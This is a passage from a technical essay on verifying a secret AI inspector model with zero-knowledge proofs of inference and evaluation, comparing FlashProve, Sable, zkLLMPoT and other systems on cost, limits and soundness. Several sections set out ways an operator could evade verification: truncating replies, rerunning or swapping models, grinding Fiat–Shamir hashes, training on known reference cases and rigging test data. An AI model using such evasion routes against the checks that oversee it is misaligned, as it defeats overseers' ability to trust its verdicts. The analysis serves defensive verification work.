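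The widely reported figure of 110 tokens per second is for batches of 24. A single request runs at less than a sixth of that speed. Batches of 64 are slightly faster, but according to the performance guide they are unreliable on cards with 80 GB.

Each request gets its own 18.78 MB proof. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Pogorelec reports that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread. Having fewer threads would therefore put a developer with an old laptop at little disadvantage.

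Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The comparison is on eight H100s and counts time per GPU. Pogorelec gives 72 times across all runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, when vLLM is most efficient. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for a rival system, gives 71 to 93 times and specifies that the baseline is prefill, the stage in which a model reads a text it already has. Reading is much faster per token than writing, so the overhead would be smaller compared with a chatbot that writes long replies. Prefill is the right comparison for an inspector, which reads a long log and writes only a word or two.

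A 70- to 95-fold overhead hardly matters for an inspector that gives a few thousand verdicts a year, because nine seconds on a GPU that rents for $3 an hour costs less than a cent. It would be unaffordable for a chatbot with millions of users. The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster per token. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

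### Limits that matter for an inspector

Solberg, who has a competing system to promote, lists several restrictions on what FlashProve proves. Some of them suit an inspector quite well.

#### One token at a time

By default, a proof covers one output token, the greedy choice after the given text. This is a severe limit for a chatbot, since a 500-token reply would need 500 proofs. But the inspector's verdict can be one token if the parties agree on symbols such as "1" for violation and "0" for no violation. FlashProve doesn't cover the random sampling that many services use to pick tokens. That also helps here, because with random sampling an operator could rerun version 2 until it got the verdict it wanted.

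The format of the answer matters because FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as valid. If version 2 answered "violation not found", the operator could cut the reply to "violation" and prove that version 2 had produced it.

Inspectors that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, as many current models do, are a harder case. The default proof would show only that the model gives that verdict when it receives both the log and the reasoning. An operator could write reasoning that leads to the verdict it prefers, and the proof would still be valid. FlashProve has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than greedy choice, so the operator keeps some freedom to steer the reply.

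#### Short texts

A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, including the instructions to the model. Logs of a large training run are far longer. The operator would have to divide a log of 100,000 tokens into at least 98 pieces. Proving these in batches would take about 15 minutes and produce 1.8 GB of proofs, and a developer would need almost half an hour to check the proofs one after another.

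Dividing the log also changes what version 2 can detect, because a run can exceed the agreed reporting threshold in total without any single piece of the log showing it. Another program would have to combine version 2's answers for all the pieces, and that program would need a proof too.

#### The integer model is a different model

Quantisation alters a model's behaviour. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer version of Maverick picked a different next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. The FlashProve team ran no tests on tasks such as answering exam questions, so it isn't clear how much these differences matter. Ordinary prose often has several good next words with nearly equal scores, so a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Verdicts on clear-cut logs are probably more stable, but borderline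 ones could flip.

These rates are much higher than the tolerances in the specification. Clause (c) allows version 2 to disagree with version 1 on 1% of the reference cases, and clause (b) allows false alarms on 0.1% of compliant logs. An operator who tested version 2 in floating point and then proved verdicts with the integer model couldn't assume that the test results still applied.

According to Song, a more basic problem arises if a provider answers customers with the floating-point model but proves with the integer one. The two will sometimes disagree, and then an honest provider can't prove its own answer. Each failure to produce a proof also reveals something about the model's hidden numbers. Song proposes keeping floating point and checking random samples of the computation within a tolerance.

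The operator of an inspector has a simpler option, because nobody is waiting for a quick reply. It can treat the integer model as version 2 from the start, test it, and take every verdict from it. An honest operator's verdict and proof will then always agree. The parties should still decide in advance how to treat a missing proof, since an operator could otherwise hide an unwelcome verdict by claiming that the prover had crashed.

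#### A limited number of proofs per commitment

The random values that hide the weights protect only a limited number of proofs. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches per commitment. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, which agrees with the 16 million in other reports. An operator who proved each verdict separately to avoid delays could prove only 688,127 verdicts per commitment.

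Even so, one H100 running full batches nonstop would need almost five years to reach the limit, so few inspectors would reach it. If one did, its operator could make a new commitment to the same weights in 39 minutes. But a hiding commitment looks random, so the developers couldn't tell whether the new one contained version 2 or something else. The operator would have to prove that both commitments hold the same weights, because otherwise it could swap the model undetected during the renewal.

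### What the team proved in Lean and what it only tested

Anthropic's model Claude did much of the work on FlashProve, including, by 杨's account, writing the code, running the tests and drafting a 114-page paper on the protocol. Constantin reports that the team stated the main security guarantees in Lean because people find it hard to audit Claude's choices. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean files make up about 95% of the project's repository.

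The Lean proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. The only program they cover is a slow verifier written in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A faster verifier, written in C++, is for daily use. The team tested it against the Lean verifier, and the two agreed on every test proof, but there is no mathematical proof that they always will. The prover has no formal proof, so people have to audit it in the usual way.

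Soundness has to hold against any prover, including a malicious one, so errors in the operator's software can't make the Lean verifier accept a false verdict. The developers can use the C++ verifier for routine cases and rerun disputed ones on the Lean verifier.

The operator takes the larger risk. The zero-knowledge theorem applies only to a prover that follows the protocol exactly, with properly random masking values. If a bug in the operator's prover repeats those values or leaves some numbers unmasked, the prover could leak the weights of version 2 without any error message, while still producing proofs that every verifier accepts.

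There is also a gap between the Lean theorems and what people believe they mean. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them, and the repository includes an interactive viewer to help. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog's guide to claims that a proof has been checked in Lean, advises running certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. The post is about a collection of AI-written mathematics papers, but an AI also wrote most of FlashProve's Lean files. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a human reader has to judge whether "soundness" in those definitions is the soundness that the developers need.

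### What the developers would know about version 2

As with a written rule, a proof for every verdict stops the operator from passing off another model's verdict as version 2's when the two differ. Likewise, an intruder who took over the operator's servers could change the verdicts but couldn't produce valid proofs for the changed ones.

The proof establishes that version 2 gives this verdict on this log. The operator may still have run any number of other models first. Song describes a similar limit for the proofs in FlashProve-Next, which show that the provider holds a record of a suitable computation but not which GPU carried it out.

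A bad model's verdicts can also have valid proofs. If version 2 returned "no violation" for every log, FlashProve would still prove each verdict in the same nine seconds. Someone harmed by a wrong verdict would learn from the proof only that version 2 produced it.

Knowing which model is running is more useful once someone has tested it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, an auditor could then tell whether the model in use is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

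The operator could also build a test out of individual verdicts. Suppose each of the 3,000 compliant logs needed for clause (b) fits into one request. Proving version 2's verdict on all of them would take 125 batches, or just under eight hours on one H100. The developers would have to download 56 GB of proofs and check them, which would take about 14 hours. They could then count the false alarms themselves, but they would also have 3,000 examples of what version 2 accepts, the kind of information the operator was trying to keep from them.

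## What the proof systems of 2026 cost and what they reveal

An operator choosing between FlashProve and its several alternatives would have to weigh speed against text length and secrecy. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the published costs of such systems, including those of zkLLM, which show where the field stood in 2024. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token of a reply, though so far only for small models. Sable is Solberg's system. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* summarises the benchmarks that Attestable, a start-up, had published by August 2026.

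| System | Model | Text length in tokens | Hardware | Proving time per token | Proof size | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | One A100 GPU | 0.39 s | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | 512 | 24-core CPU server | 0.94 s | 17 MB | Yes, by its makers' account |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 s | 141 MB | No |
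| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | About 16,000 | One H100 GPU | 0.019 s | 4.6 to 8.3 MB | Yes, by its makers' account |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Model size explains part of the spread. For each billion parameters, zkLLM needs about 30 milliseconds per token and Sable needs 0.7. Solberg attributes some of this gap to hardware, since Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's and runs them faster. Sable also does less work because it doesn't hide the weights. FlashProve, which hides them, takes about 0.6 milliseconds per token for each billion parameters the token uses.

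The systems also differ in security level and number format, and Xia and colleagues warn against comparing their costs directly. They ran two of the provers themselves. zkLLM took 47.8 seconds for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, which comes to about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. Its developers had reported 13 minutes for a model nearly twice the size. Xia and colleagues did not repeat that test exactly, since they used a rewritten public version of the code and a different variant of the same GPU.

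A test of DeepProve reached 57 tokens per minute, close to the published rate of 64. But the published rate seems to count only the proving stage. Before proving, the program runs the integer model and records its intermediate results. With that stage included, the test took 1,615 seconds for 512 tokens, or 3.2 seconds per token.

Overheads depend just as much on the baseline used for comparison. Solberg reports that a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens takes 50 times as long as running the model in Sable's own software. The proof takes about 90 times as long as running the model in SGLang, a faster program for serving models.

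The entries in Attestable's row are the company's own claims. According to noze, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that outsiders could use to repeat the benchmarks.

### What integer arithmetic does to the answers

All four systems do their matrix multiplications in integers. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimate that simulating floating-point arithmetic inside a proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

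Solberg found that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in Wikipedia text. But its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, falls only from 83.2% to 81.8%.

However, a score can drop only slightly even when many individual results change. On 1,319 school maths problems, the integer version of a related model, Qwen3-32B, failed 54 that the original solved and solved 31 that the original failed. The score fell by 1.7 points, but 6.4% of the results changed. This matters for clause (c), which counts every changed verdict, including improvements.

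Yoon and colleagues tested nine language models and found that proving time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of bits, so using even fewer bits is not an easy way to save money. Rounding the intermediate results reduced the models' quality more than rounding the weights did. In several large models, much of the loss came from a single type of lookup table, and making that table finer restored nearly all the lost quality.

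### How Sable's proofs would give away the weights

Sable suits an inspector whose weights are public, but it would eventually reveal version 2. Like FlashProve, it uses a Reed–Solomon code, which turns a column of about 8.4 million weights into 16.8 million encoded numbers. Any 8.4 million of these numbers determine the whole column, just as any two points determine a straight line.

Each proof reveals 612 of the column's entries to the verifier, in 153 randomly chosen groups of four. The choice changes from proof to proof, so a developer who kept T proofs would expect to have a fraction 1 − e^(−153T/2^22) of the column. This fraction reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs, and the developer could then compute every weight. At 16,384 tokens per proof, that is about 311 million tokens of logs. Several developers could reach this total by pooling their proofs.

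Solberg plans to remedy this with a second proof, in zero knowledge, that the Sable proof passes the verifier's checks. The developers would receive only this second proof, which would also be much smaller. So far Solberg has built one component, which handles the verifier's hash computations and would add about 6% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens.

### Where the time goes

A prover has to account for every intermediate number the model computes. Cryptographers call these numbers the witness. For a text of 4,096 tokens, Sable's witness has 83 billion numbers, more than twice as many as the model has weights. For 16,384 tokens, it has about 600 billion.

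The prover generates these numbers, called the witness, in remainder arithmetic, commits to them, and runs the sumcheck and lookup arguments over them. It then opens the commitments by proving what they contain at the points the verifier asks about. Xia and colleagues timed these steps in six provers and found no common bottleneck. On a text of 2,048 tokens, zkLLM spent 44% of its time generating the witness. Another prover spent 56% on commitments, and a third spent more than 80% on sumcheck.

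Speeding up one step therefore has a limited effect on total proving time. Xia and colleagues cite a GPU design that made sumcheck eight times faster but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster. They also tried four improvements to zkLLM in succession, but some cancelled out the others, and the proving time only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

Opening the commitment to the weights takes as long for a short text as for a long one. In proofs of fine-tuning, it took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, so very short texts are inefficient to prove. Very long texts are also inefficient, because a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text four times as long needs about sixteen times as many comparisons. Sable took 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens but 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens each.

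An operator might want to put several developers' logs into one proof to share the fixed overhead. Solberg warns against this for Sable, because whoever checks a batch needs all the texts in it. FlashProve avoids the problem by giving each request in a batch its own proof.

Memory limits the size of the model and text a prover can handle. For a model with only 0.27 billion parameters, DeepProve needed 60 GB of RAM to process a text of 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024. When Xia and colleagues tried it on a model with 7 billion parameters, it failed in every configuration. Sable ran out of memory on a 96 GB GPU when Solberg gave it a text of 32,000 tokens. With any of these systems, an operator would have to split a training log of 100,000 tokens into parts.

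### The inspector's bill

If the developers' logs come to 10 million tokens, proving the verdicts at FlashProve's 110 tokens per second takes about 25.3 GPU-hours, which costs $76 at $3 per GPU-hour. At zkLLM's speed, the same job would have taken about 1,090 GPU-hours.

FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens per request raises the cost. If the instructions to the model take up 200 tokens, each request has room for 824 tokens of log, and the total rises to 31 GPU-hours. The operator might also overlap neighbouring pieces of the log by half, so that a suspicious passage is less likely to be split between two requests. That doubles the total to 63 GPU-hours, which still cost less than $200.

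The developers would have the harder job, because the overlapping pieces produce about 24,000 proofs, which take up 456 GB and take 115 hours to check one after another. If Attestable's figures are right, its system would need 52 GPU-hours for the 10 million tokens without overlap, but the developers would download about 5 GB at most and finish checking in under seven minutes. For an inspector with long logs, the length limit and the proof size can matter more than tokens per second.

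### Proving only a sample of the verdicts

The operator can avoid most of this work by proving only a random sample of its verdicts. It first publishes all its verdicts and commitments to the logs. The developers and the operator then choose k verdicts together, using the same kind of coin toss that picks training runs for closer inspection. The operator proves those k verdicts, and if it can't produce one of the proofs, the parties treat that verdict as false.

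Let s be the share of published verdicts that version 2 would not have given. The chance that k random picks include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)^k. If 1% of the verdicts are false, 300 picks catch the operator with 95% probability. The logs make about 12,100 non-overlapping pieces. Proving 300 of them takes 47 minutes, compared with 31 hours for all of them.

Sampling works well against an operator that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but 300 picks from 12,100 would catch a single changed verdict only 2.5% of the time. If that verdict were important, the fine would have to be more than 40 times the operator's gain from changing it for the expected penalty to outweigh that gain.

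The parties can close part of this gap by requiring a proof for every "violation" verdict. A wrongly accused developer has good reason to ask for one. But a developer who benefits from a false "no violation" verdict won't complain, so the other parties depend on the sample to check those verdicts and may want a larger sample.

The operator must not be able to choose the sample. If the parties derived the sample from a hash of the published verdicts, the operator could keep changing a random number in one of its commitments and recomputing the hash until the sample missed the false verdicts. In the example above, a sample misses them 5% of the time, so about 20 attempts would usually be enough. If the parties choose the sample by a joint coin toss instead, the operator gets only one attempt.

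#### Checking a sample of the computation

Other methods sample parts of a single computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to the values of all the network's neurons. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer and recomputes its value from the weights and the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check, working backward until it reaches the input.

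Following a path back to the input ties the answer to the text that the customer sent. A simpler test that checked one random neuron anywhere in the network would often miss a substituted model if the neuron was in an early layer, because in the experiments the traces of such a model usually went wrong only in the late layers.

The method takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, it caught substituted models and several kinds of forged record. However, its formal guarantee covers only the substitution of a model that behaves very differently. Version 2 is a retrained version 1, and the two may agree on almost every log, so the guarantee might not cover an operator that quietly went back to version 1. The method also reveals some of the weights to the verifier, so the operator of a secret inspector would need to add zero knowledge,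 which Anchuri and colleagues discuss.

Song's proposal, FlashProve-Next, checks a sample of the computation in zero knowledge. At its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch shortcuts that save companies money, such as switching to a smaller model, and states that the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output. An inspector's output is only one bit, so a small change could be enough to falsify the verdict. Full proofs of a random sample of verdicts are therefore better suited to inspectors.

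### What proofs reveal besides the weights

Most systems hide a model's weights but publish its architecture, such as the number, type and size of its layers. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier proofs for image-recognition networks also disclosed how the layers connect. In its scheme, the prover commits to the architecture as well as the weights, and proves that the architecture is valid. On the network VGG16, with 64 computations in a batch, this made proving 30% slower than with the best earlier scheme.

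In *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026) use a table to describe a network's layout. The table grows with the number of matrices, whereas older methods need one that grows with the number of weights. They expect this to work for networks with up to a billion parameters. Version 2 may well be larger, and the 30% figure comes from image recognition, so the cost of hiding a large language model's architecture is uncertain.

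The operator may not need this protection. The developers have version 1, and if version 2 is the same network with new weights, they already know its architecture. They would learn something only if the operator had also changed the design, for example by adding layers.

The instructions given to the model are more likely to matter. In Sable, the verifier must see the whole text, including any instructions that the operator puts before the log. If these list the tricks that version 2 should look for, the developers can read the list. Song's design commits to hidden instructions together with the weights. It also requires that a proof's size and arrival time not depend on secrets, since either could otherwise reveal the length of the hidden instructions.

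A published architecture gives the developers less reassurance about the model's size than it seems to. Xia and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can choose weights that make a large network compute only what a much smaller one would. A proof of the model's arithmetic is valid whether or not the provider has done this, so the remedy is to test how well the committed model performs.

### What soundness rests on in practice

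#### Correct constraints

The verifier checks a list of equations and range limits, called constraints, meant to describe the model's computation completely. If a constraint is missing, the prover may be able to choose a number that the model should have determined. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, point out that attackers have already used such gaps to forge transactions in other zero-knowledge systems.

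Programmers have a reason to remove constraints, because each one adds proving time and many are redundant. Suppose a computation contains the constraints x + y = 10, x between 0 and 10, and y between 0 and 10. Either range limit follows from the other two constraints, so a programmer could safely delete one. Deleting both would let a prover use x = 25 and y = −15.

Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes a constraint only if the remaining ones imply it, and that detects circular cases like this one. On networks compiled by two widely used programs, it removed a quarter of the constraints on average and cut proving time by a third, without making any new forgeries possible.

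Failing to link a commitment to the computation is just as serious. Xia and colleagues report that the rewritten zkLLM code still accepts a proof after someone changes the weights, because it doesn't tie the weights' values to the claim. A proof with this flaw would not show which model gave the inspector's verdict.

The developers can guard against this by altering the weights, the log, the verdict and the lookup tables one at a time and confirming that the verifier rejects each forgery. Tests can miss an error, so a mathematical proof about the constraints is better. Solberg proves that each building block of Sable's constraints allows exactly one output for a given input and that no number wraps around. FlashProve's Lean proofs reduce the same risk.

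#### A safe replacement for the verifier's questions

In a published proof, the Fiat–Shamir hash generates the verifier's random questions. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens needs about 506,000 of them. As in the matrix test, the prover can cheat if the hash's input omits anything the prover can still change.

The remedy is to hash everything in a fixed order, starting with the model commitment, the log and the verdict. Sable hashes each message together with its length, so that two different series of messages can't give the hash the same input. Solberg also requires verifiers to get the model commitment and a fingerprint of the lookup tables from a public registry, never from the prover. An operator that supplied its own tables could change what the model computes without altering the weights.

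The prover can also retry after a failed attempt to cheat. A live verifier would notice a million failures, but nobody sees failed attempts at a published proof, so the chance of cheating successfully in a single attempt must be extremely small. Solberg puts it at 2^−103 for Sable, so even 2^64 attempts would succeed with a probability of at most 2^−39, or about one in 550 billion. This calculation treats the hash as a perfectly random function, an assumption that is standard but unproven for any real hash. It also depends on parameters that outsiders can check. Attestable advertises a similar 100 bits of security, but noze notes that the company has not published the parameters behind that figure.

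## zkLLMPoT: proving scores on tests chosen after the model is fixed

Clauses (b) on false alarms, (c) on agreement with version 1 and (f) on equal treatment all concern how version 2 behaves over many logs, so they need a proof of evaluation.

Systems for proving such scores on neural networks of practical size appeared in 2024. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proved a model's outputs over a dataset and packaged the proofs into an attestation that a model with fixed, secret weights reached a stated score on public inputs. ZKAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), requires more of the trainer, who publishes hashes of the training data and the weights and proves that the training was honest. A user can then send any audit function of the data and weights, and the trainer proves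 its result. ZKAudit reveals the network's architecture and does not protect against manipulated data.

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, extends proofs of evaluation to language models with billions of parameters. "PoT" stands for "proof of training", but the proof covers only the finished model's score, not the training steps. The computation needed for the proof therefore doesn't depend on how long the training took.

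### The protocol

In the paper, an auditor tests a trainer's model. With the developers as the auditor and the operator as the trainer, the protocol goes as follows:

1. The developers fix the measure, such as the number of false alarms, and the range of scores they will accept. The operator turns the measure and the network's architecture into a fixed set of constraints.
2. The operator publishes a commitment to version 2's weights.
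3. The developers pick the challenge set, which consists of test logs the operator hasn't seen, and send it over.
4. The operator runs version 2 on the logs and proves the score. The proof starts from the score and works backward through the layers to the logs, with sumcheck for the matrix products and lookup tables for most other functions.
5. The developers check the proof and accept version 2 if the score is in the agreed range.

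The developers should ask for a count of false alarms instead of the loss, which is the system's default measure. For a single answer, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. If version 2 picks the more probable of two answers, a false alarm means that it gave "no violation" a probability below one half, so the loss on that log is above 0.69. If the average loss over the compliant logs is 0.01, as many as 1.4% of them could be false alarms, which is 14 times what clause (b) allows.

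Other measures require changing only the last part of the constraints. *zkLLMPoT* mentions the difference in loss between two groups of texts, a score on requests that a model should refuse, and the loss on a particular text, where a very low value suggests that the model memorised that text in training.

### Proving time

For a text of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. Each figure is a sum of separate measurements of the main operators on synthetic data of the right dimensions, not a timing of a complete proof. For the 13-billion-parameter model, some parts of the sum are interpolated from measurements at other sizes.

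The commitment takes a further 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, at the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, about half an hour for a model with 13 billion parameters. The operator makes the commitment once per version.

Proof time grows more slowly than model size. The smallest model in the study has 0.125 billion parameters and takes 15.7 seconds, while a model 104 times larger takes only 8.3 times as long. In the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, softmax, the function that turns scores into percentages, takes more than half the time. The number of softmax values depends on text length and network design, and it grows more slowly than the number of weights.

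Testing clause (b) on 3,000 logs of 512 tokens would take 34 to 49 hours on one A100 GPU for the smaller models and four and a half days for the largest. FlashProve needs less than eight hours on an H100 for 3,000 longer logs and a far larger model. But the developers could check 3,000 of the new proofs in about 21 minutes, if the measurements carry over to complete proofs, whereas checking FlashProve's would take them 14 hours.

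The commitments also suit a secret inspector because they hide the weights perfectly. Only their binding depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve.

### Why the model has to come first

The accuracy attack by Luck and colleagues worked because the provider knew the audit data before committing to a model. To rule out such attacks, they define security for the whole audit, including the choice of data. They add relaxed knowledge soundness to the usual requirements of completeness, binding and zero knowledge. Under this requirement, except with a small probability, an operator who passes must know weights that match the commitment and have a slightly weaker form of the required property over the whole population of inputs. The weaker form is unavoidable because no sample of reasonable size can distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.0999% from one of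 0.1001%.

Their template for a secure audit, called commit-sample-prove, uses the same order of steps as *zkLLMPoT*. The provider commits to the model, the auditor draws a random sample of inputs, and the provider proves that the model passes on them. The template works with any suitable commitment scheme and proof system, so the operator could keep this order and use a faster prover.

The main theorem puts an upper limit on a cheat's chance of success. It is the proof system's own error plus the chance that a bad model passes on a random sample. The difficulty in proving this is that a commitment could in principle match several models, so an operator might try to answer each sample with different weights. The argument deals with this in three steps:

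1. Run the cheating operator until it produces an accepted proof, and extract the weights it used.
2. Rewind it to the moment just after the commitment, give it a new random sample and extract the weights again. (This is possible in a mathematical argument, which treats the operator as a program that can restart from any point.)
3. Compare the two sets of weights. If they differ, the operator has opened one commitment in two ways, which binding rules out. If they are the same, the weights already existed when the new sample arrived, and a bad model rarely passes on a sample that is independent of it.

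Luck and colleagues turn this into a formula for error rates. Let t be the error rate the auditor wants and δ a margin. The model passes if its measured error on n random inputs is at most t + δ. A model whose true error is at most t will pass, and a model that passes will have a true error of at most t + 2δ. Each of these guarantees fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 10,000 inputs and a margin of two percentage points, that is below 0.1%. An auditor who wanted an error of at most 5% would accept a measured error of up to 7% and could rely on the true error being no more than 9%.

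A margin of two percentage points is useless for clause (b), where the limit is 0.1%. Passing versions with a true rate of 0.05% while guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.1% requires a δ of 0.025 percentage points, which takes about 29.5 million logs at 95% confidence. The number is so large because the formula holds for every error rate and so doesn't account for how little the rate of very rare errors varies from one sample to the next.

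### The numbers for clause (b)

Under a simpler rule, the developers need to draw just 3,000 compliant logs, and version 2 passes only if it raises no false alarm on any of them. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it gets each log right with probability 0.999 and all 3,000 with probability 0.999^3000, or 4.97%. A higher rate makes passing less likely. A version that breaks clause (b) therefore passes less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. In general, ruling out a false-alarm rate of p or higher at this confidence takes about 3/p compliant logs with no false alarms.

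The share of passing versions that are good can still be below 95%. If an operator submitted only bad versions, all those that passed would be bad. An operator could also keep trying, since submitting versions with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The estimated chance of forging a proof in *zkLLMPoT* is about 2^−127, so a bad version is far more likely to pass through lucky sampling than through a forged proof. The developers should count failed attempts or ask for more logs. About 6,900 clean logs give 99.9% confidence.

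The rule is also hard on honest operators. A version with a true rate of 0.03%, comfortably within clause (b), would raise at least one false alarm in most samples of 3,000. The developers can make the test fairer by drawing more logs and tolerating a few false alarms. The last column of this table uses FlashProve's speed on one H100, for logs that fit into a single request:

| Compliant logs | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at 0.03% | Proving time |
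|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5.0% | 41% | 8 hours |
| 6,300 | 2 | 5.0% | 71% | 16 hours |
| 10,600 | 5 | 4.8% | 90% | 27 hours |
| 17,000 | 10 | 4.9% | 98% | 44 hours |

All four tests protect the developers about equally well. The extra logs mainly benefit the operator, who has enough GPU time but depends on the developers for the logs.

### Where the logs come from

These calculations assume that the test logs are independent random draws from the compliant logs that version 2 will read once deployed. This assumption could fail in several ways.

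The 3,000 logs may not be independent. If they come from 30 training runs with 100 logs each, and version 2 treats all the logs of a run alike, the developers have only 30 independent observations. Seeing no false alarms in 30 observations only rules out a false-alarm rate above 9.5%.

If a small developer writes 2% of all logs, a fair sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of its logs. Even if none of those 60 causes a false alarm, the false-alarm rate for that developer could still be almost 5%.

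New hardware or software may also change what compliant logs look like, and the test doesn't measure how the model handles formats that didn't exist when the developers drew the sample. A random sample is unlikely to contain the input that triggers a rare hidden behaviour.

Someone also has to choose the logs, and neither side is neutral. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) point out in *OATH* that a dishonest auditor could rig the test data just as a dishonest provider could. A developer who preferred version 1 might submit bizarre but compliant logs until version 2 failed.

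Choosing the test data jointly avoids this. In *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), the test data come from a transparent procedure that combines commitments with coin tossing, so neither party can manipulate them. With 10,000 samples and a model made of 100 small decision trees, the fairness proof takes 42 seconds to produce and two seconds to check. For the inspector, each developer could commit to a large pool of unused logs. Once the operator has committed to version 2, a joint coin toss would pick the 3,000 logs for the test. The developers would still have to make sure the pools were representative and the logs compliant.

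Money can also encourage cooperation. In one scheme that Luck and colleagues review, the provider commits to its model, the client commits to the test set, and both put down a deposit. The client then reveals the test set. If the provider proves the promised accuracy, the client pays for the service. Otherwise, the provider loses its deposit.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) tries to avoid the need for a fresh test by certifying that a model generalises beyond the data the provider committed to. Its threat model assumes that the provider has not forged these data, so the developers would need some other reason to trust the operator's data.

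Even a perfect sample of compliant logs can't show whether an inspector catches violations. A version that always answered "no violation" would raise no false alarms and pass every test in the table. To rule out such a version, the developers also need logs that contain violations.

### Agreement with version 1

Clause (c) provides some of that if its list of reference cases includes violations that version 1 caught. But everyone knows the list in advance, so the operator can train version 2 on it. Version 2 would then satisfy the clause as written, but its score would be weak evidence of how well it performs on other logs.

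To check that the two versions would agree on at least 99% of future logs, the developers again need a fresh random sample. The operator proves how many of version 2's verdicts on the sample differ from version 1's. At most ten disagreements in about 1,700 logs would give the developers 95% confidence.

The next update is harder to compare because both versions are secret. *zkLLMPoT* allows for statements about two committed models, such as that the newer one scores better than the older one on the auditor's texts. The operator could also prove that versions 2 and 3 disagree on at most ten of the sampled logs. It would have to run both models inside the proof, which roughly doubles the work when they are the same size, but neither model's verdicts would need to be public. If each update may change 1% of verdicts, though, ten updates may change almost 10%, so the developers should also keep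 comparing new versions with version 1.

Requiring a high agreement score can conflict with the reason for the update, since version 2 is supposed to disagree with version 1 on logs written to evade version 1. If such logs made up 3% of the sample, a version 2 that caught them all would fail clause (c), while one that judged every log as version 1 did would pass. The parties could restrict the comparison to logs that version 1 judged correctly, but someone would have to decide which logs those are.

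### Equal treatment of developers

Research on group fairness offers several formulas for clause (f). The most common is demographic parity, under which each group gets the same share of positive decisions. This makes sense for loans or job interviews but not for an inspector, since a developer who breaks the rules more often should get more "violation" verdicts. Predictive equality, which requires equal false-alarm rates, is closer to what the developers mean. (Individual fairness, which FairProof certifies for one input at a time, is a statement about a region of inputs.)

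#### Testing each developer's logs

Luck and colleagues also give a formula for demographic parity, and it works for false-alarm rates if the sample contains only compliant logs. The size of the smaller group determines the strength of the result. Even if version 2 treats two developers exactly alike, showing that their false-alarm rates differ by less than one percentage point takes about 350,000 logs from each.

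Repeating the test for clause (b) on each developer's logs separately takes much less computation. If every developer's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, no two rates can differ by more than 0.1 percentage points. With eight developers, this takes 24,000 clean logs and about 62 hours of proving with FlashProve. The confidence stays at 95% however many developers there are, because a version that raises too many false alarms for one developer still has to pass that developer's test.

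But an honest operator is also much less likely to pass. A version with a false-alarm rate of 0.03% for every developer would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing all eight tests. If each developer's test used 17,000 logs and allowed ten false alarms, that chance would rise to 88%, but the developers would have to find 136,000 fresh logs in total.

#### Certificates from live data

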